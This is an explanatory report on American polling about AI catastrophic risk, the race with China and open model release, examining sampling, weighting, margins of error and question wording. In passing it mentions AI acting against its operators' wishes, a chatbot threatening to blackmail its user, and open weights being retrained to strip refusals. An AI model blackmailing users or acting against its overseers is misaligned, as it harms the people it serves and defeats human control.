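# What Americans think about the AI race, open release of AI models and catastrophic risk

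## Who polls Americans on AI risk, and how should the numbers be read?

US pollsters now regularly ask the public how dangerous artificial intelligence is, whether the country should try to build it before China does, and what companies should be allowed to do with their most powerful systems. The polls' sponsors range from universities to lobbying groups, and results on what seems to be the same question can differ widely. Much of the difference comes from whom pollsters interview and how they word the question, so readers need to know both to interpret a percentage.

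### Terms

An AI model is a program that learns from data how to do tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. What a model learns is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by retraining it to answer requests it used to refuse. People who use ChatGPT don't get a copy of its weights. OpenAI keeps them on machines it controls, so it can watch for abuse or shut the service off.

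Open release, which polls usually call "open source", means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download them. Outsiders can then study and adapt the model without asking permission, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some developers instead restrict access tightly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, only to a vetted group of defensive partners, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a polling report from the AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation.

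Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. This could happen if people misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon, or if a model acts on its own against its operators' wishes.

The AI race is the competition to build the most powerful AI first, and the phrase can refer to a race between countries or between companies. On the race between countries, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) cites President Donald Trump's declaration that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ..." alongside Joe Biden's emphasis on keeping the technology from adversaries such as China. Campaigners for a slowdown tend to mean the race between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman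 AI* (2025) accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others of openly racing towards human-level systems and beyond. A poll respondent who hears "the AI race" may have either meaning in mind.

### Who runs the polls

Research centres and universities treat AI as one public issue among many and do not campaign on it. Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington. AP-NORC is a joint centre of the Associated Press, a news agency, and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) lists both as funders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center belongs to the University of Pennsylvania. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut fully funds the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup is a commercial polling company with its own long-running surveys.

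News organisations mostly hire outside firms to run their polls. CBS News works with YouGov, an online polling company. Fox News has a Democratic firm, Beacon Research, and a Republican one, Shaw & Company Research, jointly direct its polls (Fox News, 2026). Politico uses Public First, whose *The opposition to data centers* (2026) draws on a Politico series that ran from January to July 2026. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) is a hybrid, supervised by a Harvard professor and two polling executives.

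Other groups publish polls in support of a particular policy they want. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) favours safety evaluation of models before release and oversight of the computing infrastructure behind AI. It describes itself as an independent research organisation, but its founder and executive director, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, which AIPI describes on its staff page as an advocacy and lobbying non-profit.

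In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The letter, quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, says the prohibition should last until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". Fortune (2025) reported that new polling came out alongside the letter. Because public opinion is part of FLI's case, the way FLI measures it deserves close scrutiny.

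Demand Progress has the narrower aim of opposing federal attempts to stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws, and it led a coalition of more than 250 groups against one such attempt. For Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025), the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November 2025.

Industry also polled voters that same week, with the opposite aim. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, published a Morning Consult survey of 1,978 registered voters, taken from 22 to 24 November. In *National Tracking Poll* (2025), TechNet presents the survey as support for a single national AI policy in place of state rules. Less than a month later, Morning Consult polled 1,800 voters for the other side of the dispute. Its client, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the large technology companies, announced that voters wanted states to keep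 their powers.

The industry spends more on persuasion. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI, an advertising offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future (a super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). Both groups want federal rules to govern AI, although a spokesman for Leading the Future told CNBC that it did not oppose state laws in principle.

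A sponsored poll can still be accurate. Sponsors usually influence which questions are asked and which answers make the headline, and readers can check both if the full questionnaire is public. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) publishes its full wording. It also reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions word for word and got similar results. This is decent evidence that AIPI's sample was sound, but it doesn't show whether the questions were fair, since YouGov used the same ones.

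### Finding people to ask

A probability panel starts from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew Research Center mails invitations to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service file and asks for the adult in each household with the next birthday. Nearly every adult in the country has some chance of being selected, and nobody can volunteer. Panel members then answer surveys for years, mostly online, for small payments.

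Pollsters invite people at random, but most don't take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports the losses at each step of its June 2026 survey. About 12% of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 86% of the members sampled for this survey completed it. The overall response rate was therefore about 3%. The rate for AP-NORC, whose AmeriSpeak panel also recruits by telephone and by knocking on doors, was 7.4%. With rates this low, the people who respond could differ considerably from those who don't.

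Opt-in panels are made up of people who signed up themselves, often through an advertisement or a customer list. Pollsters can use them to survey several thousand people quickly and cheaply. But nobody knows any person's chance of ending up in the sample, as Gallup explains in an account of its own practice. Some members take surveys constantly for the rewards and rush through them, and automated programs posing as people are a growing problem. Gallup still uses opt-in samples for some work, but says research has consistently found probability samples more accurate. The pollster Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, is blunter and cites the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main body, which advises against calling such samples representative. AIPI and the Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll both use opt-in panels.

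YouGov adds a step in which it matches respondents to a model population. For an October 2026 survey, it interviewed 1,045 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched that population in gender, age, race and education (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo 2026, *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters*).

Some pollsters still use the telephone. Quinnipiac has a computer generate phone numbers at random, and live interviewers call each one at least three times if necessary. Fox News draws its numbers from a national file of registered voters. In July 2026, about three quarters of its respondents spoke to an interviewer by phone, and the rest answered online through a link sent by text message.

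Every pollster then weights the answers to make the sample more like the population. If graduates make up half of the respondents but a third of the population, each graduate's answers count for less and everyone else's for more. Pollsters usually weight by at least age, sex, race and education. Pew Research Center also adjusts for party, religion, volunteering and how often people use the internet. Internet use matters particularly for AI polls, because people who answer online surveys for small payments are plausibly more comfortable with new technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting on those two traits alone would not remove that difference. These adjustments cannot correct careless answers either, so pollsters screen for them. AP-NORC removed 83 interviews in July 2026, while AIPI keeps people who fail its attention checks but counts their answers for less.

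Polls also differ in the population they cover. "Adults" is the widest group. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a slightly narrower one, adult citizens. "Registered voters" leaves out citizens who have not registered, and "likely voters" narrows the group again by a method each pollster chooses. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo identified likely voters with three questions, about following campaign news, voting in midterm elections and intending to vote in November, and gave likely voters somewhat more weight. Voters are on average older and better educated than adults as a whole, so wherever opinion varies with age or education, a poll of likely voters will give a different figure from a poll of adults, even if both are conducted well. Press releases can obscure these differences, as when TechNet describes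 what "the vast majority of Americans" want based on a sample of registered voters.

### The margin of error

A pollster who interviews a random sample will miss the true figure by some amount through luck alone. The margin of sampling error says how large that miss is likely to be. At the usual 95% confidence level the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of people interviewed and p is the share giving a certain answer. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin. The summer 2026 survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 1,320 respondents, and the formula gives ±2.7 percentage points.

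Annenberg reports a margin of error of ±3.5 points for its 1,320 interviews, compared with ±2.7 for a simple random sample of that size. The margin is larger because the sample is weighted. Some people's answers count for much more than others', so the sample carries less information than its size suggests. The correction for this is called the design effect, which Annenberg puts at 1.67. The margin grows with the square root of that number, about 1.29, and 2.7 × 1.29 is roughly 3.5. The 1,320 interviews are therefore about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample.

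Smaller groups have wider margins of error. In AP-NORC's July 2026 survey, the margin was 3.7 points overall, 5.4 for Democrats and 8.2 for independents. Comparisons between surveys are also less certain, because each survey has its own error. Between two samples like Annenberg's, a shift of less than about five points may be chance. Annenberg's comparison is somewhat more reliable because it went back to the same people, and 93% of those interviewed in the spring answered again in the summer.

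The published margins are less comparable than they look. The last column below applies the simple formula to each sample.

| Survey | Population | Source of sample | Interviews | Published margin | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Adults | Probability panel | 3,488 | ±1.8 | ±1.7 |
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | Adults | Probability panel | 1,165 | ±3.7 | ±2.9 |
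| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Adult citizens | Probability panel | 1,320 | ±3.5 | ±2.7 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May 2026 | Adults | Random phone numbers | 1,316 | ±3.4 | ±2.7 |
| Fox News, July 2026 | Registered voters | Voter file | 1,003 | ±3 | ±3.1 |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, November 2026 | Registered voters | Opt-in panels | 2,150 | ±2.1 | ±2.1 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Likely voters | Opt-in panels | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 |

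The Harvard CAPS/Harris margin of error matches the simple formula, so it doesn't appear to account for weighting. The same is true of the ±2.2-point margin that Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports for FLI's survey of 2,000 adults. AIPI's larger margin suggests that it did account for weighting, which would make its poll look less precise to a reader comparing printed margins. For opt-in samples, any margin of sampling error is doubtful. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) restricts the measure to samples in which everyone has a known chance of selection. Some opt-in pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", which is written the same way but rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

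Even for a perfect random sample, the margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is selected. It leaves out errors from who agrees to join a panel and from the wording and order of the questions, which do not shrink as the sample grows. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) have proposed that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" covering every source of error, but none of the polls in the table reports one.

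TechNet's questionnaire is a good example of how question order can matter. Morning Consult asked voters to choose between one national AI policy and fifty state policies. It then told them that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and put a series of statements to them, nearly all of which favoured a national standard or warned of harm from state laws. After that it asked the original question again, "after learning more". The summary at the front of TechNet's document gives the second result.

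### Forms of question

In an agree/disagree question, respondents judge a single statement. AIPI used this form to ask whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. In a support/oppose question, respondents judge a policy, such as mandatory safety testing before release. Neither form mentions what they might have to give up.

A forced-choice question asks which of two or more opposed positions is closer to the respondent's view. AIPI accepted "not sure" as an answer, but TechNet made people pick a position "even if neither is exactly right", which counts undecided people as supporters of one. A forced choice is a trade-off question when each option includes something the respondent probably wants, such as safety in one and staying ahead of China in the other. Trade-off questions are harder to write fairly because the pollster decides how large each sacrifice sounds.

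Level-of-concern questions offer answers from "very" to "not at all" concerned. Headlines commonly add "very" and "somewhat" together, which groups mildly uneasy people with frightened ones. People can also reasonably worry about something they think is improbable, so concern doesn't show what they expect to happen. Likelihood questions measure expectation directly, but the results still depend on the wording. The AI Policy Institute reports how many people believe AI "could" accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and anyone who thinks this is possible can say yes. The Future of Life Institute set a much higher bar, counting harm as "likely" only at a 61% chance or higher.

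Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, inflates agreement in agree/disagree questions. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes the same tendency to answer "true" and "yes". According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, the tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and when an interviewer is present. Pew recommends offering a choice between alternative statements instead. Gallup has found that people on opt-in panels agree more readily than people in random samples. AIPI's questions on keeping AI under human control use an agree/disagree format on an opt-in panel, so both the format and the sample expose the results to this bias. One of the questions also combines two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should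 ensure it is addressed, so someone who accepts the danger but distrusts Congress has no good answer.

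## How many Americans think AI could cause a catastrophe?

In September 2026, several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival, soon after a series of warnings from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, described both events in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading US companies to slow down together, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman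 endorsed the idea. President Trump disagreed, and on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

### The polls of September 2026

Politico's pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

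Some coverage overstated the 63% result. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a judgement about risk as fear, and Landymore's headline described most of the country as "terrified". But about two fifths of the 63% chose "moderate", and a person can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it. Counting only "significant" and "almost certain" gives 37%. Even the 17% who chose "almost certain" are hard to interpret, because if respondents were judging whether AI *could* destroy humanity, some may be nearly sure that it is possible without expecting it to happen. The published margin of error, ±2.2 points, matches the formula for a simple random sample, so it is probably a little too small.

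Two weeks later, on 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults. It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The combined 73% is ten points above Politico's figure, but this doesn't show that fear grew in those two weeks, because Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with. Something can threaten human survival without ending it, "could potentially" hedges the threat twice, and respondents only had to be somewhat concerned to count toward the 73%.

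CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is an even lower bar than a worry about survival, since it could include worry about a self-driving car.

Many Americans seem to think AI executives are sincere about the technology's danger but still don't trust them. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity mean it, as The Express Tribune reported, and 26% thought such statements were marketing to make the products look more powerful. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had not much, and just 3% had a lot.

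### People using AI to do harm, or AI acting on its own

Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI systems acting on their own, the danger Coxon and Hubinger mainly drew attention to. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions). Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that AI would not harm humanity.

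The Quinnipiac question forced a choice, so the 33% are people who worry *more* about autonomous AI, and many of the 52% who picked misuse may worry about it too. When CBS News asked about autonomous AI without making people choose, a majority said they were worried. The Quinnipiac question also didn't specify how bad the harm would be, so someone who picked misuse could have been thinking of an engineered virus or of faked videos before an election. The 52% is therefore weak evidence of which catastrophe people fear, though it does suggest that they find human malice easier to imagine than AI acting on its own.

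A year earlier, Demand Progress, the group that campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws, had asked about misuse in much more specific terms. The polling firm Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults online from 6 to 11 September 2025 for Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). It asked whether "in the next few years" AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave the examples of developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Overall, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample, 66% said yes.

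This question is one of the few that usefully set a deadline. Its examples are a problem, though, because they include blackmail, which isn't a catastrophe. A respondent who had read about a chatbot threatening its user could say yes without believing that AI will help anyone build a nuclear weapon. The question also asks only what "could" happen, so it is surprising that 37% didn't say yes.

YouGov (2026) asked about some of these fears separately in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April 2026. Respondents rated their concern about ten possible results of AI, chosen at random from a list of fifteen. For "the creation of harmful weapons", 44% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. For "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", 57% were very concerned and 23% somewhat concerned. Only deepfakes (convincing faked video and audio) had a larger share of very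 concerned people. In the same survey, 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Four in five people were therefore concerned about humans losing oversight, which is roughly the first step in the experts' account of extinction, but fewer than half were concerned about extinction itself. Some of those concerned about oversight were probably thinking of something much more ordinary, such as an insurer letting software decide claims.

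### Concern, likelihood, risk and priority

Someone who agrees with Hubinger that AI has slightly more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years should answer no if a pollster asks whether extinction is likely. The same person would probably say they are "very concerned", because a one in ten chance of everybody dying is appalling. They would presumably also call the risk significant and want governments to treat it as a priority. So the same belief can put a person among the sceptics in one poll and among the most alarmed in another. A fatalist who expects extinction but thinks nobody can prevent it might call it likely yet see no point in making it a priority.

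Even answers about likelihood are hard to take literally. In a Yahoo poll, for which YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults online from 23 to 27 October 2025, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. But Android Central reported that 61% in the same poll said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving and never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% must have called both outcomes likely. Both could happen, since people could destroy humanity with an AI less intelligent than they are, but the overlap suggests that many respondents use "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine that".

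YouGov's survey five months later also supports this reading. YouGov asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people, and 54% said this was at least somewhat likely or had already happened, while 27% thought it unlikely. The more plausible explanation is that many people will call either outcome likely, depending on which one the pollster describes, though opinion could have moved that far over a winter.

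*The Argument*, a magazine that runs its own polls, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The "could" in that headline is weaker than the "likely" in the finding. Yahoo's figure from seven months earlier was almost twice as high, but there is no reason to think fear halved in that time. "Destroy humanity" can mean wrecking civilisation and leaving survivors, whereas extinction leaves nobody. The two polls also covered different populations. Still, anyone who quotes either figure as the share of Americans who expect AI to wipe out humanity should know about the other.

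The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Respondents can use it to report how worried they are, taking into account how unlikely the event seems, or how bad they think the event would be if it happened. Almost everyone would be concerned about the end of the human race in the second sense. In 2026, YouGov also asked its question about the end of the human race with "a technology" in place of AI, and 41% were concerned, four points fewer than for AI in the spring survey. The share should have been higher than for AI, because anyone who worries that AI will end humanity ought also to worry that some technology will, and fear of nuclear weapons should have added to the number. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the similarity of the two results suggests that part of what pollsters record as fear of AI is a more general unease about where technology is heading.

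Questions about whether AI risk should be a priority are the weakest evidence of what people expect to happen. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% agreed when YouGov put the statement to 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute that July. The poll offered no opposing view, so people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown probably raised the figure. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could also reasonably agree, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

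People can want the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority without thinking extinction is likely. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk that Soares gave on AI and extinction, and 89 people answered both before and after it. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, but only 57% put the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 40% or higher. So at least 36% supported making the risk a global priority while putting its probability below 40%. The audience was not representative of the general public, but there's no obvious reason to expect the public to link priority and probability more closely.

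Quinnipiac's September poll found a similar gap in a national sample. While 38% were very concerned about human survival, 74% thought it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI systems. So at least 36% of adults strongly wanted guardrails without being very concerned about survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in AP-NORC's autumn poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect the workforce. Respondents could give either answer without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they could call both goals important without giving anything up.

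The table sets out what respondents had to accept to be counted in each figure.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
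| Yahoo, October 2025 | At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |

Even the two questions about concern are 28 points apart. The September warnings came between them and may explain some of the gap. The wording surely explains some too, since "will cause the end of" is much stronger than "could potentially threaten". YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74%, so roughly a third of the gap comes from how the pollsters handled undecided respondents.

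### The same question since 2023

So comparing different polls by date can't show whether fear has grown. Landymore writes that two thirds of Americans believe there is "now" at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, but coverage of the Politico poll gives no earlier result for the same question. Measuring a trend requires the same wording each time, and YouGov appears to have the longest series that meets this requirement. YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ...".

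| Date | Interviews | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | n/a | 36% |
| March 2025 | n/a | n/a | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

The first row comes from YouGov's original poll and the second from YouGov (2023). MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the low point at the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives both figures for that year. Concern fell by about ten points and then rose again, so that in the spring of 2026, after three years of very rapid progress in AI, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been in the spring of 2023. Both changes are too large to be sampling error if the published margins of roughly ±4 points are accurate, though that is a generous assumption for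 opt-in panels.

YouGov's first poll took place weeks after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months, when ChatGPT was less than half a year old. The series therefore starts at a moment of alarm. Had it started in late 2024, the same figures would look like a steady rise. The concern of 2023 faded within two years even though the technology kept improving, which is a reason for caution about the September 2026 results as well.

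The share of people who are unconcerned about the danger has changed more than the share who worry about it. In November 2023, 47% were not very or not at all concerned and 11% were unsure. By the spring of 2026, 38% were unconcerned and 18% were unsure. The simplest explanation is that, on balance, most of the people who stopped being unconcerned became unsure, but nobody followed the same people over time to confirm this.

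The results aren't perfectly comparable, even though the question's wording was identical. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions. In 2026 it came at the end of a long survey, after respondents had rated their concern about deepfakes, surveillance and harmful weapons and considered whether AI should make decisions about deadly force. Those earlier questions might have made people more pessimistic, or made extinction seem remote compared with more immediate problems. The population surveyed also narrowed from all adults to adult citizens. These changes are unlikely to have produced a ten-point dip and recovery, but they could easily hide or create a difference of two or three points.

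Concern probably reached a new high in September 2026, though the evidence is incomplete. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published that month, gives figures by ideology. It found that 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, their increase alone would raise the national figure by nearly five points, unless moderates became less worried. Part of that increase may well have come before the warnings, since 52% of Democrats were already concerned in the spring.

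In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollster describes as little changed from March. If the warnings had any effect, it may have been limited to people's views on the distant catastrophes they were about.

### Who is worried

Until recently, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to fear an AI catastrophe. In August 2023 the radio station WIOD reported on a YouGov poll of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. That wording is very easy to agree with, which helps explain why the figures are higher than any in the table of polls above. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey the parties were still close, with 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned about the end of the human race. Fewer independents were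 concerned (38%), and 22% of them were not sure.

By September there was a partisan gap. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was wider on AI's risks in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI risks very serious. "AI risks" may have meant jobs or data centres to many respondents, so the question doesn't measure belief in catastrophe.

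YouGov's figures by ideology suggest that liberals became more worried between 2023 and September 2026, while conservatives were about as worried as before. This is not quite what one would expect if Trump's "hoax" remark had caused the partisan gap, although the timing fits and partisans often follow their leaders on subjects they know little about. Perhaps his position kept conservatives from becoming more worried too, or perhaps liberals came to distrust AI because of its closeness to the administration. A poll could help to distinguish these explanations by comparing reactions to the same warning with and without the president's reply. Harris and Trump voters were, however, equally likely to call AI's destruction of humanity "almost certain".

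Men and women differ far more in their general view of AI than in their concern about extinction. In the spring survey, 39% of men and 23% of women expected AI's effects on society to be positive, but 45% of men and 46% of women were concerned that it would end the human race. Concern also varied little by age, from 43% to 48% across age groups, though people under 30 were the least likely to say they were not concerned at all (8%, against 16% of all respondents).

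Education mattered more, mainly because people with a college degree were more likely to say they were not concerned. Among those with a degree, 43% were concerned and 48% were not. Among those without one, 46% were concerned, 32% were not and 22% were unsure. Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to be very concerned (25% and 27%, against 14%). These differences are just large enough to take seriously, given that the survey included only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic respondents.

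At the end of 2024, 36% of all adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. MarketingProfs reported that the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. These people were rating their own knowledge, and people who read a lot about AI have probably also read many warnings about it. Even so, the higher figure doesn't fit well with the idea that the fear comes mostly from ignorance.

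## How much do Americans care whether the United States leads in AI?

President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That argument should appeal most to people who already want the United States to be ahead. Most Americans say they do, at least when pollsters ask about leadership without mentioning anything the country might have to give up for it. It is less clear how strongly they want it, and pollsters have written very different headlines about fairly similar answers.

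### One opinion, two headlines

In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was, if at all, for the United States "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. In Pew's summary, 43% said extremely or very important and 22% said not too or not at all important.

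The question is mostly well designed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) showed some respondents the answers from "extremely" down and others from "not at all" up, so a habit of picking the first answer would not favour either end. But people answering online had no "not sure" option, and almost nobody left the question blank. When the same survey asked whether the United States or China is ahead and offered "not sure", a third of adults chose it. Some of the 34% who called leadership "somewhat important" may not have had much of an opinion.

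Eight months earlier, RAND, a non-profit research organisation, had published a far more emphatic result in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In spring 2025, it asked 2,000 members of its American Life Panel to rate how important it is for the country to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the US national interest). RAND reported that 37% gave a 10 and 72% gave at least a 6. The published distribution implies a mean of about 7.3 and a median of 8. RAND answered "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

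The answers to the two surveys differ much less than the headlines do. In RAND's survey, 44% gave a 9 or a 10, almost exactly the share who answered "extremely" or "very" important in Pew's. If Pew had also counted "somewhat important", it would have reported 77%, slightly more than RAND's 72%. The headlines differ mainly because RAND counted every score above the midpoint of its scale, while Pew counted only "extremely" and "very" important. RAND's word "crucial" is defensible if it fits a score of 8, since 56% gave 8 or more. The 72% figure is poor evidence for it, because it includes the 15% who gave a 6 or a 7.

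The results do differ at the top of the scale, which 37% chose in RAND's survey and only 22% in Pew's. Numbered scales probably encourage people to choose the maximum. More than half of RAND's respondents chose 0, 5 or 10 on its eleven-point scale, which suggests that many were answering "no", "don't know" or "yes". On Pew's scale, people with strong but not extreme views could choose "very" instead of the maximum. RAND's question was also slightly broader, covering the use of AI as well as its development, and the surveys were more than a year apart. Enthusiasm for leading may have fallen in that time, but the questions are too different to tell.

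In a third survey, Gallup interviewed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which is in the same range as the other two surveys. Overall, roughly three quarters of Americans attach at least some importance to leading in AI, and somewhat under half attach a great deal.

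### Who cares most

Pew's results vary widely between groups, and most of all by age.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
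| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| Bachelor's degree | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% | 35% | 24% |

People under 30 are the only group in which more respondents rated leadership at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Gallup found nearly the same age pattern a year earlier. *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025) reports that 26% of people under 30 called it "very important" for the country to have the most advanced AI, compared with 64% of those aged 65 and over. RAND's ratings also rose with age.

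Young people's growing dislike of AI is an unlikely explanation for the age gap, because Gallup found the full gap in the spring of 2025, when young Americans were apparently still slightly optimistic about AI. The British firm Public First asks people every year whether AI will make society better or worse. In 2025, Americans aged 18 to 24 who expected improvement outnumbered those who expected harm by four points, but by 2026 the pessimists led by 13, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026). A more likely reason for the gap is that older people care more about national standing in general, though none of these surveys tested that.

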